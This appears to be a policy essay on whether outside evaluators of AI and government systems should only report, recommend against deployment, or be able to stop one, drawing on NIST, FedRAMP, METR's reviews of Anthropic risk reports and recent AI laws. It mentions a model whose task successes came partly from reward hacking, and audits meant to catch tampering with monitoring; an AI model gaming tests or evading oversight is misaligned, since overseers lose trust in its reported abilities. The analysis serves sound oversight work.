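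The two men sued, and in January 2026 they settled for $600,000, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), a statement from their side. They wrote in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the settlement confirmed they had permission for their work. The settlement leaves open whether they stayed within the contract, because it isn't a court finding.

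The dispute was about permission to test a building, so it supports the reporting-only view indirectly. DeMercurio and Wynn could find the courthouse's weaknesses, but their skill gave them no authority over the building. They relied on someone else to have that authority and use it properly, and they were jailed when this was in doubt.

### How a federal agency authorises a system

US federal agencies have a procedure for deciding whether a computer system may operate. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) assigns the decision to an authorising official, a senior manager who accepts the residual risk and answers for doing so. The assessors test "controls", which are safeguards for security or privacy, such as encryption or limits on who can open a file. The process has five main steps:

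1. The authorising official chooses an assessor and determines how independent the assessor must be, after consulting the agency's inspector general and others. An independent assessor can have no actual or apparent conflict of interest over the system. NIST's *RMF Assess Step FAQs* require a team independent of the agency's own staff when a security failure could do moderate or high damage.
2. The assessor writes a test plan, which the official approves. The assessor then carries out the tests and reports whether the controls work, with recommendations for fixing any that don't.
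3. The system owner, who is responsible for building and running the system, makes the first repairs. The assessor retests them and adds the new results to the report without changing the original ones.
4. The owner writes a plan for the remaining repairs, with resources and completion dates.
5. The official reads the reports and the plan, consults colleagues responsible for risk across the agency, and authorises the system or refuses. An authorisation can carry conditions and an expiry date.

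The owner can dispute a finding in an addendum but cannot change the finding itself. If the authorising official accepts a fault, the fault stays in the report and the agency keeps monitoring it. Anyone who investigates a later accident can therefore see what the assessor reported and who accepted the risk. The official can also withdraw the authorisation if the risk becomes unacceptable.

If the benefits office in the earlier example followed this procedure, the testers would report the trick with the blank box, and the head of the fraud unit, as the tool's owner, would fix it and ask for a retest. The director could then refuse to authorise the tool, or authorise it for six months on condition that staff review each flagged case before stopping anyone's payments.

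The director might still know nothing about the 4,900 honest claimants flagged by mistake, because NIST's assessors test only security and privacy controls. So officials also need to request reports on errors like these. Officials following NIST's procedure also largely take the agency's mission as given, so they may never ask whether the agency should be scoring claimants for fraud.

### How AI evaluators and developers describe the role

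Major AI developers and evaluators describe outside evaluation in similar terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices among the forum's members, companies that develop advanced AI models. An outside assessor might check a developer's tests, test the model by other methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The forum says this work can complement "but not replace" the company's own safety processes and governance. It says developers evaluate whether the residual risk is acceptable, and assessors' recommendations should inform their decisions.

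OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. It lists three kinds of claim that evaluators usually test: that a model can do something, that its safeguards resist an attack, or that it performs better or worse than another model. The list does not include claims about whether the model should be released. OpenAI wants reports to be detailed enough for decision-makers to understand which claims the evidence supports.

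The UK's AI Security Institute is cautious for a different reason. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, it judged the science "too nascent" for evaluators to certify that a system is safe. It described evaluators as constructive partners to developers, and evaluations as a tool for people deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. This is a reason to wait, since better tests could one day support certification. The institute also wanted to define in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a danger threshold. If a developer had promised not to release any model above that threshold, the evaluator's measurement could come close to deciding whether the model is released.

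METR says it publishes its research and assessments so that "the public, governments, and companies can make informed decisions". Like the authorising official's assessor, it leaves the decision to others, but it also wants people outside the organisation to see the evidence. METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses significant free access to their models.

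The broad agreement among these four bodies lends the view only modest support, because all of them have practical reasons to describe the evaluator's role as limited, whether or not a limited role is best for the public. OpenAI and the forum's other members would lose power if evaluators could stop a release, and METR and the institute need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

The forum's own account also shows that reporting can come close to advising. In what it calls a holistic review, an outside assessor examines the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough. If the assessor finds that the evidence doesn't support that conclusion, they have rejected the developer's stated reason for launching the model, even without recommending that the launch be cancelled.

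### Why keep testers out of the decision

NIST's main reason for naming an authorising official is accountability. Only the official can accept the risk, and they cannot delegate that responsibility. If an evaluator also had to approve a release and something went wrong, the company could blame the experts it had relied on, and the evaluator could say that it had tested only what the company showed it.

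However, having a single decision-maker helps only if somebody can hold that person accountable for bad decisions. For example, a minister can dismiss the head of a benefits office, and a court may be able to overturn the office's decisions.

The second argument is that testers may not know enough to decide. Suppose a hospital's appointment system has a flaw that would let an intruder read patients' records. A tester can estimate how hard the flaw is to exploit, but whoever decides whether to shut the system down until engineers repair it also needs to know how many appointments the hospital would have to cancel, whether staff could manage on paper, and what the law requires. NIST expects authorising officials to balance security and privacy against the organisation's needs. A tester who sees only the flaw would tend to overrate the case for shutting the system down.

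Outside evaluators only test how a system fails, which is a good reason not to let them decide alone. It is a weaker reason to ignore their opinion on deployment, because the official can weigh that opinion with everything else. Testers may also know more than the developer about the potential harm. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside specialists in biology can notice dangers that AI researchers miss. A company's executives know what a model will earn, but they may have no special knowledge of how its misuse could harm people who aren't customers.

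Keeping testers out of the decision may also help protect their findings from pressure. Test results often depend on judgement. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes a person. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and excluding them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

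If a rule had banned the release of any model that could complete 10-hour tasks, METR's decision about whether to exclude those successes would have determined whether OpenAI could sell the model. OpenAI would have had a strong reason to argue for excluding them, and METR would have known that its choice could cost the company a lot of money. Without such a rule, METR could report both numbers and explain the difference.

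Companies still have reason to pressure evaluators who only report, because a damaging report can delay a launch, put off customers or attract regulators. OpenAI's earlier contracts gave evaluators no power over releases but still required the company's written approval for publications. A rule that protects the evaluator's text, like NIST's ban on changing the assessor's original results, addresses this problem more directly than keeping the evaluator out of the decision does.

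The last argument is that companies will show more to evaluators who cannot stop a launch. Evaluators already do a lot to earn developers' trust. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. An evaluator that demanded a veto might lose access to such models and have much less to report.

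This is probably the most practical argument for the view, but it depends on access being voluntary. A government that required developers to admit evaluators would remove much of the companies' leverage. Even without such a law, a developer that wanted public trust might accept a stricter evaluator because that evaluator's approval would be worth more.

### When the person deciding also sells the product

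The main objection to applying the security model to AI companies is that their leaders sell the systems under review, which an authorising official in a government agency does not usually do. Company leaders can lose revenue or fall behind a competitor if they delay a release.

NIST's process guards against this kind of conflict. According to *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems*, a set of online notes on the process, an authorising official cannot also be the owner of the system they authorise, so the owner needs someone else's approval. OpenAI separates the roles less completely, because the leaders who make the final decision also run the business that earns money from the model.

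Government officials have their own reasons to approve a system. The director of the benefits office might have promised to reduce fraud or already spent much of the budget on the tool. NIST's authorising officials also choose the assessor and approve the test plan, so an official determined to launch could arrange an easy test. Keeping the official separate from the system's owner makes this less likely but doesn't guarantee a disinterested decision.

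A company's leaders also have reasons to say no, because a harmful release could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Leaders do sometimes hold back valuable products, as when OpenAI stopped work on Astra and Anthropic paused general release. But those reasons are weaker when the harm would fall on people who aren't customers, or when the damage would be more than the company could pay for. NIST tells authorising officials to consider the risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation. An executive can consider the same risks, but the company's investors may want a different decision.

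The objection also makes publication more important. In an agency, an assessor's report can be useful without being published if the official who reads it is reasonably impartial. When the person reading it has a financial interest in the outcome, outsiders need to see the evidence to judge whether the decision was sound. A company's right to redact a report therefore weakens the reporting-only model more than the same right would in an agency.

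A supporter of the view could accept this whole objection and still keep testers in a reporting role, because it does not follow that the tester should decide. The decision could go to someone with less to gain. A developer could let a board member with no responsibility for revenue refuse a release, and could make every approval expire after a fixed period. It could also send that person the evaluator's full findings, as OpenAI has agreed to do for its Safety and Security Committee in the Transluce pilot. The board member would still belong to the company, which would also have chosen the evaluator.

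## The view that evaluators should be able to recommend against deployment

On this view, an evaluator may write "do not deploy" in its report and give reasons. An official or the company's leaders still make the decision, as they do in security testing, and they are free to disagree.

### What a list of faults leaves out

Readers of a report that lists weaknesses and repairs can easily conclude that the system will be fit to deploy once it is repaired. In the hypothetical benefits office, closing the one loophole the red team found would have left the director with a report showing no unresolved problems, even though three out of four of the tool's flags were wrong.

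Adding the tool's wrong flags to the list would only partly solve this. The tool's owner could enter them in the repair plan as "reduce error rate", with a completion date, even if nobody knew how to do that with the office's data. An evaluator able to make an overall recommendation might say that the tool should not launch until the rate falls below a stated level, and that further work probably won't achieve this.

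Evaluators may also find a serious problem that their contract gives them no way to report. The red team might well have noticed the 4,900 wrongly flagged claimants while checking scores, but the office had hired it to look for ways to evade the tool. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a narrow scope can let an organisation meet its commitments in form only, leaving critical risks unexamined. They would let auditors widen an inquiry after it starts, because important problems may not appear before then.

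A written recommendation also leaves a record. Suppose the director launches the tool after reading a list of twelve faults, two of them unrepaired. Investigators in a later inquiry would find that the director had accepted two known risks, as officials often do. If the report had also advised against launching, they would find that the director had overruled the evaluator, and would ask why. A director who expects that question has a reason to work out a good answer beforehand. Whether this is enough to change decisions is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on who can read the report. If it stays confidential, the people who overruled the advice may be the only ones who know that it was overruled.

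Critics can object that such advice exceeds an evaluator's competence. Evaluators can partly answer this by stating exactly what their advice is based on. In the earlier hospital example, the tester is qualified to say that intruders could read patients' records and that no available measure would prevent this while the appointment system runs, but not that patients would be better off without the system.

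### Three ways to provide for a "no"

The simplest option is an open-ended clause in the contract, such as "The evaluator may report any matter that, in its judgement, bears on whether the system should be deployed, including matters outside the agreed tests." The clause places little burden on the company and lets the evaluator report an unexpected problem, but it does not provide the time or access to investigate one.

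Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's safety framework, comes close to giving this role to the outside organisations that review its risk reports. They must protect confidential information, but can otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review. In the policy, Anthropic asks them whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risk. It doesn't ask them whether to deploy a system, but a reviewer could recommend against deployment as a way to reduce the risk.

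Financial auditing offers a more formal model. Auditors of company accounts give one of four kinds of opinion, and an evaluator of the benefits tool could use the same four:

| Opinion | In a financial audit | For the benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair | The tool stays within the office's limit on wrong flags |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except on a particular point | The tool stays within the limit, except for self-employed claimants |
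| Adverse | Errors undermine the accounts as a whole | The tool exceeds the limit, so the case for launching it fails |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion | The office withheld the data needed to count wrong flags |

The disclaimer would be especially useful for AI because developers control what evaluators see. It would go further than Transluce's right to publish a list of the requests that OpenAI refused, since a company that refused requests would not get an opinion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they cite financial auditing standards as a precedent.

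An adverse opinion, however, requires a standard that the system can fail. Accountants have detailed rules, but Brundage and colleagues find few substantive standards in existing AI regulation, which generally requires companies to have some kind of safety policy. An adverse opinion on a model would therefore often mean that the developer had broken its own policy, and a developer with a vague policy would be hard to fail. Simply advising against deployment doesn't require a standard, but the evaluator has to persuade readers that its reasons are good.

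Finally, a law or contract could require the company to accept the advice or explain publicly why not. Companies listed in Britain have long followed a similar "comply or explain" rule for the code on how their boards should operate. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily when it recorded which outside recommendations on gpt-oss it had rejected and why. Brundage and colleagues propose including the company's responses in the final audit record where appropriate, so that readers can see its objections and how the auditor dealt with them. Anthropic promises to explain in each risk report whether the benefits justify the risks, but its rules on external review do not require it to answer the reviewers.

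A company could easily satisfy a duty to explain with a sentence such as "we considered the advice and are confident in our safeguards". The duty would be worth little unless it required an answer to each of the evaluator's reasons, signed by the person who made the decision. If part of the answer were confidential, the company could give the full version to its board or a regulator.

Outside advice would also have to come before the launch, and Anthropic's procedure shows how easily it can arrive late. The company usually seeks some informal outside feedback on a draft risk report. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy, then approve the report and decide on any deployment. In a formal external review, the reviewers receive the report after that approval, within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment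 publicly within 30 days. Risk reports appear every three to six months and do not accompany each new model. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board's review, but even that would come after the executives had decided.

### FedRAMP and Microsoft's government cloud

The US government has tried a version of this arrangement in FedRAMP, a programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies. A company that wants to sell a service hires an accredited assessor, who tests the safeguards, tries to break in and writes a report. Under procedures that FedRAMP is now phasing out, the report includes a recommendation on certification. An agency can authorise the service for its own use, and FedRAMP reviews the evidence so that other agencies need not repeat the work.

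An assessor can decline to recommend a service. FedRAMP then postpones the meeting at which the assessor presents its results until the company has resolved every issue preventing a favourable recommendation. This gives the assessor some control over the timetable, but it also means that officials hear the presentation only after the recommendation has become favourable.

The arrangement worked badly for GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data, according to a ProPublica investigation. The Justice Department authorised GCC High in early 2020 and soon began using it. FedRAMP began its review that April. Microsoft's assessors were Coalfire and then Kratos. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to put in their official reports. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both firms had privately admitted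 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft.

Kratos still recommended the product. It denied that it would ever sign off on something it could not fully vet, and said that Microsoft had submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. Microsoft said it had always responded to requests and knew of no private channel.

FedRAMP's staff wanted diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers, but never received any they considered adequate. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work. Microsoft objected, with the Justice Department's support. John Bergin, who represented the company, argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the department and the assessor. A new director restarted the review in 2024. His team examined two of the many services in GCC High and reported a "lack of confidence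 in assessing the system's overall security posture".

FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024 anyway. The reviewers had noted that refusing authorisation would affect agencies already using it. The authorisation came with conditions and a cover report warning agencies about deficiencies and unknown risks. Microsoft has called recent reporting on the subject flawed and says the service passed an exhaustive technical review.

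According to the former reviewer, the assessors told FedRAMP in private that they could not see enough to judge the system, while the official paperwork supported authorisation. If that is right, they needed a disclaimer. The agency that houses FedRAMP told ProPublica that assessors should state such problems as formal findings. That is harder to do when the company being assessed pays them. But payment can't explain everything, because FedRAMP's own reviewers did not work for Microsoft and they also authorised a system they could not vouch for. By then, agencies had depended on GCC High for years. The warning in the cover report at least put the doubts on record, but ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff to do thorough reviews themselves.

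Letting evaluators recommend against deployment could also lead companies to favor evaluators who rarely do so. Brundage and colleagues would counter this with standard contracts, accreditation and an oversight body that could inspect auditors' work and revoke their credentials. FedRAMP, which had some of these powers, put Kratos on a corrective plan that could have ended in the loss of its accreditation, because it thought the firm should be pushing Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed, gave some of its assessors more training and stood by its recommendation. Anthropic has adopted a different check. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has had the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers and to request a review itself.

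### What a frontier AI auditor would conclude

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues would subject AI developers to something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a good result for one product can hide a greater danger elsewhere. Some of the 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work if auditing became common.

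Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence to place in the result. The cost figures are the authors' very rough estimates:

| Level | Length and cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | No evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
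| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | No undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring systems; collusion among several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed restrictions | Entirely new methods of evasion |

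At the first level, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. At the second, they interview staff, read records of past decisions and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all developers of frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At the time, they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

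An audit report would state its scope, its assurance level, the auditor's conclusions and reservations, the reasoning behind them, and recommendations for fixing any problems, but not whether the company should release a model. The closest example is the second-level finding that a company followed its release procedure. An auditor who found that the company had not followed it would weaken the case for release, as in the Frontier Model Forum's holistic reviews, but would not advise against release. Adding such a recommendation would barely change the report's format, but the company would have to agree to hear a very different kind of advice.

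Most of the examples are favourable. Brundage and colleagues explain that auditors would work with companies and let them fix problems before publication. This makes sense for problems the company can fix, but as with FedRAMP's postponed meetings, outsiders might never learn how serious the problems were when the auditor arrived.

These audits also wouldn't apply to the benefits office, because they cover only the companies that develop the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues expect other assessments to address how an AI system behaves in a particular setting.

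If some evaluators can recommend against deployment, readers may assume that an evaluator who doesn't do so approves of it. The public tends to believe that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less, a mismatch that Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap." A finding of "no evidence" of danger after three weeks of limited testing could mislead people in the same way. Stating the assurance level helps, as would the proposal's expiry rule, under which a finding lapses when the company changes something important, such as the tools a model can use.

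A more direct remedy would be to make every evaluator recommend deployment, recommend against it or state that they have no opinion, with reasons in each case. Nobody could then mistake an evaluator's silence for approval. Some evaluators would probably give no opinion every time to avoid conflict, and others would do so because they were unsure. The UK's AI Security Institute might have done so because it was unsure, since it thought the science too young to certify that a system is safe. Even so, if evaluators kept giving no opinion, the public would learn how little anyone could vouch for.

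### METR's verdict on an Anthropic risk report

METR came close to giving an adverse opinion in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model that could do research by itself might greatly speed up dangerous work, including the development of more powerful AI. METR judged that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

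Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at one in a thousand. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

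Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 people below 50% and one unknown.

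METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to show that the model could not fully automate research, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had evidence besides Anthropic's. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had needed to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone.

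The review also suggests how evaluators can keep to what they know. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. METR thought this was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in subjects such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It said so, and still gave a firm view on the survey, on which it had done relevant research.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft review in April. It expected Anthropic to respond by clarifying that one employee had not directly answered and by adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These corrections would make the report more accurate but would not change the survey or fill the gap in the argument, so METR's main finding was the same in its review of the corrected version.

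METR published that review alongside its original one and advised readers to use the original. Readers could see what METR thought before Anthropic responded, which FedRAMP's procedure tends to hide. The terms of the exercise allowed Anthropic to veto both documents, but it did not.

METR reviewed an argument and did not say whether Anthropic should release a model. Opus 4.6 was already on sale, and its months of public use were part of the evidence that it was safe. An evaluator would not have had that evidence before the launch. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have rated some of the problems as critical if the answers had not reassured it. METR used that rating only for problems serious enough to make it reject a report's key conclusion. If METR had made the same criticisms before the release, they could have led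 to an adverse opinion or a disclaimer.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the company's next report, from August. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is closer to a dispute about deployment than a complaint about a survey is, because a company that places its model below a threshold may not take the precautions tied to that threshold.

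## The view that an outside body should be able to stop a deployment

Some people think a regulator, a licensing body or a court should be able to stop a deployment even if the developer objects. Few existing laws give anyone that power over a general-purpose model. METR, for example, could publish its view that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold, but only Anthropic could act on it.

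### What current law requires

| Instrument | Does it require testing? | Does it require an audit? | Can an outsider stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers must publish and follow their own framework for assessing catastrophic risk | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
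| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Yes, for models that pose "systemic risk" | No, but its voluntary code of practice usually calls for outside evaluation | Yes, the European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| White House Accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | Companies promise to monitor safety, with no set tests | Companies promise to hire an outside auditor | No |

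California's law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. Rules written too early could entrench methods that don't work, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm.

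SB 53 gives some legal force to companies' promises, including OpenAI's commitment on residual risk. A large developer that fails to follow its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so each penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

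New York came closer to restricting deployment. In 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and made the law more like California's. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

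The EU has gone furthest toward giving an outside body this power. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks. Companies that sign the code of practice also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The European Commission can arrange its own evaluation and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before a launch, so it would usually be acting on a model already in use.

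The White House Accord is a set of promises by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the companies signed it on 29 September 2026, when the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described several layers of oversight, from internal risk reviews to outside auditors whose reports the companies' boards would review independently.

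The companies agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, launch a model the next day and receive the audit months later without breaking its promise.

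### Authorities that control a use

Public bodies have more power over particular uses of AI. In a Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterward, and then checks a weekly sample for later patients.

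If the physician finds no bad prescriptions for the first 100 patients, Utah can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below 3%, because a system with a 3% error rate would get through 100 patients without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 patients without a mistake, Utah can be equally confident that the rate is below about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but it could kill people if the system prescribed blood thinners. These calculations assume that the physician notices every mistake.

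A red team could look for ways to trick Nolla's system into prescribing something dangerous. Utah's conditions also produce evidence about ordinary mistakes with ordinary patients, which red teams often aren't told to look for. And because the state approved a single task, it could limit the treatments to ones where a mistake would probably do little harm.

California used a similar power to restrict Waymo, whose driverless taxis already had a long record on the road. On 11 November 2026 the state barred them from freeways after several entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*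 (2026).

In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California could accept that figure and still impose the ban, because an average over all driving is weak evidence of how a car behaves at a closed freeway. The state didn't have to wait for an injury or take every Waymo car off the road.

Medical research has a more formal veto. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people before it begins. Under the federal Common Rule, a board has at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other connection to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and the institution's leaders cannot overrule a refusal, though they may block a study the board has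 approved. OpenAI's closest equivalent is its Safety and Security Committee, which the company says can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed.

The board must decide whether the risks to participants are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study could produce. It can therefore refuse a study even if the researchers have fixed every fault anyone has found. But under the Common Rule, boards are supposed to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. A board reviewing a trial of an AI system that reads X-rays could consider whether missed tumours would harm the patients in the trial, but not whether success would eventually leave hospitals with too few radiologists. Many boards are also independent only of the research team, because they belong to the university or hospital whose studies they review.

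### How Washington took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government stopped a general-purpose AI model that was already on sale. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export control powers that barred foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

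Anthropic had 90 minutes to do this, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Amazon had warned officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that could expose Fable's hacking abilities. Amazon took the warning to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was familiar with Mythos because large banks planned to use it.

Anthropic disputed the evidence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak was used to find a few minor, known software flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying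 to defeat Fable's safeguards, and none had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to every company would halt almost all new releases.

The government let selected government organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which is a much vaguer condition than passing a test.

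The government had shown that it could stop a leading model within hours, but outsiders had little basis for judging whether it should have. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticised the order as improvised and warned of a suspicion that officials were picking favourites. It noted that the shutdown also cut off allied governments that had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical computer systems. If Anthropic was right that rival models could find the same flaws, the order did little to keep that ability from attackers.

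Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments under a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. The administration instead intervened again that summer over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and in August it met leading AI companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. It kept the resulting rulebook private, which smaller AI companies disliked, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

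### Licences, approvals and a standards body

Two days before the order, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a permanent version of this power in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared advanced AI models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify. Models above a certain size would have to undergo tests by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if, given the results, it judged the risk unacceptable. It could run the tests itself or authorise and inspect private testers. Amodei would limit the power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

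The US Senate already had a bill with a similar aim, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

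Drug approval is stricter than either proposal. Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must provide evidence from controlled trials that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. The regulator can therefore refuse a harmless drug that doesn't work. This system would suit Nolla's prescribing tool, which has one purpose and identifiable patients. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody can run a trial for every use customers might find. Drug approval is also slow. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants faster approval for drugs that AI helps to discover.

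In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed that AI companies fund a standards body with independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. At first, companies would voluntarily give the new body their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

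Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026. Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The September accord requires companies to hire auditors but does not create a standards body.

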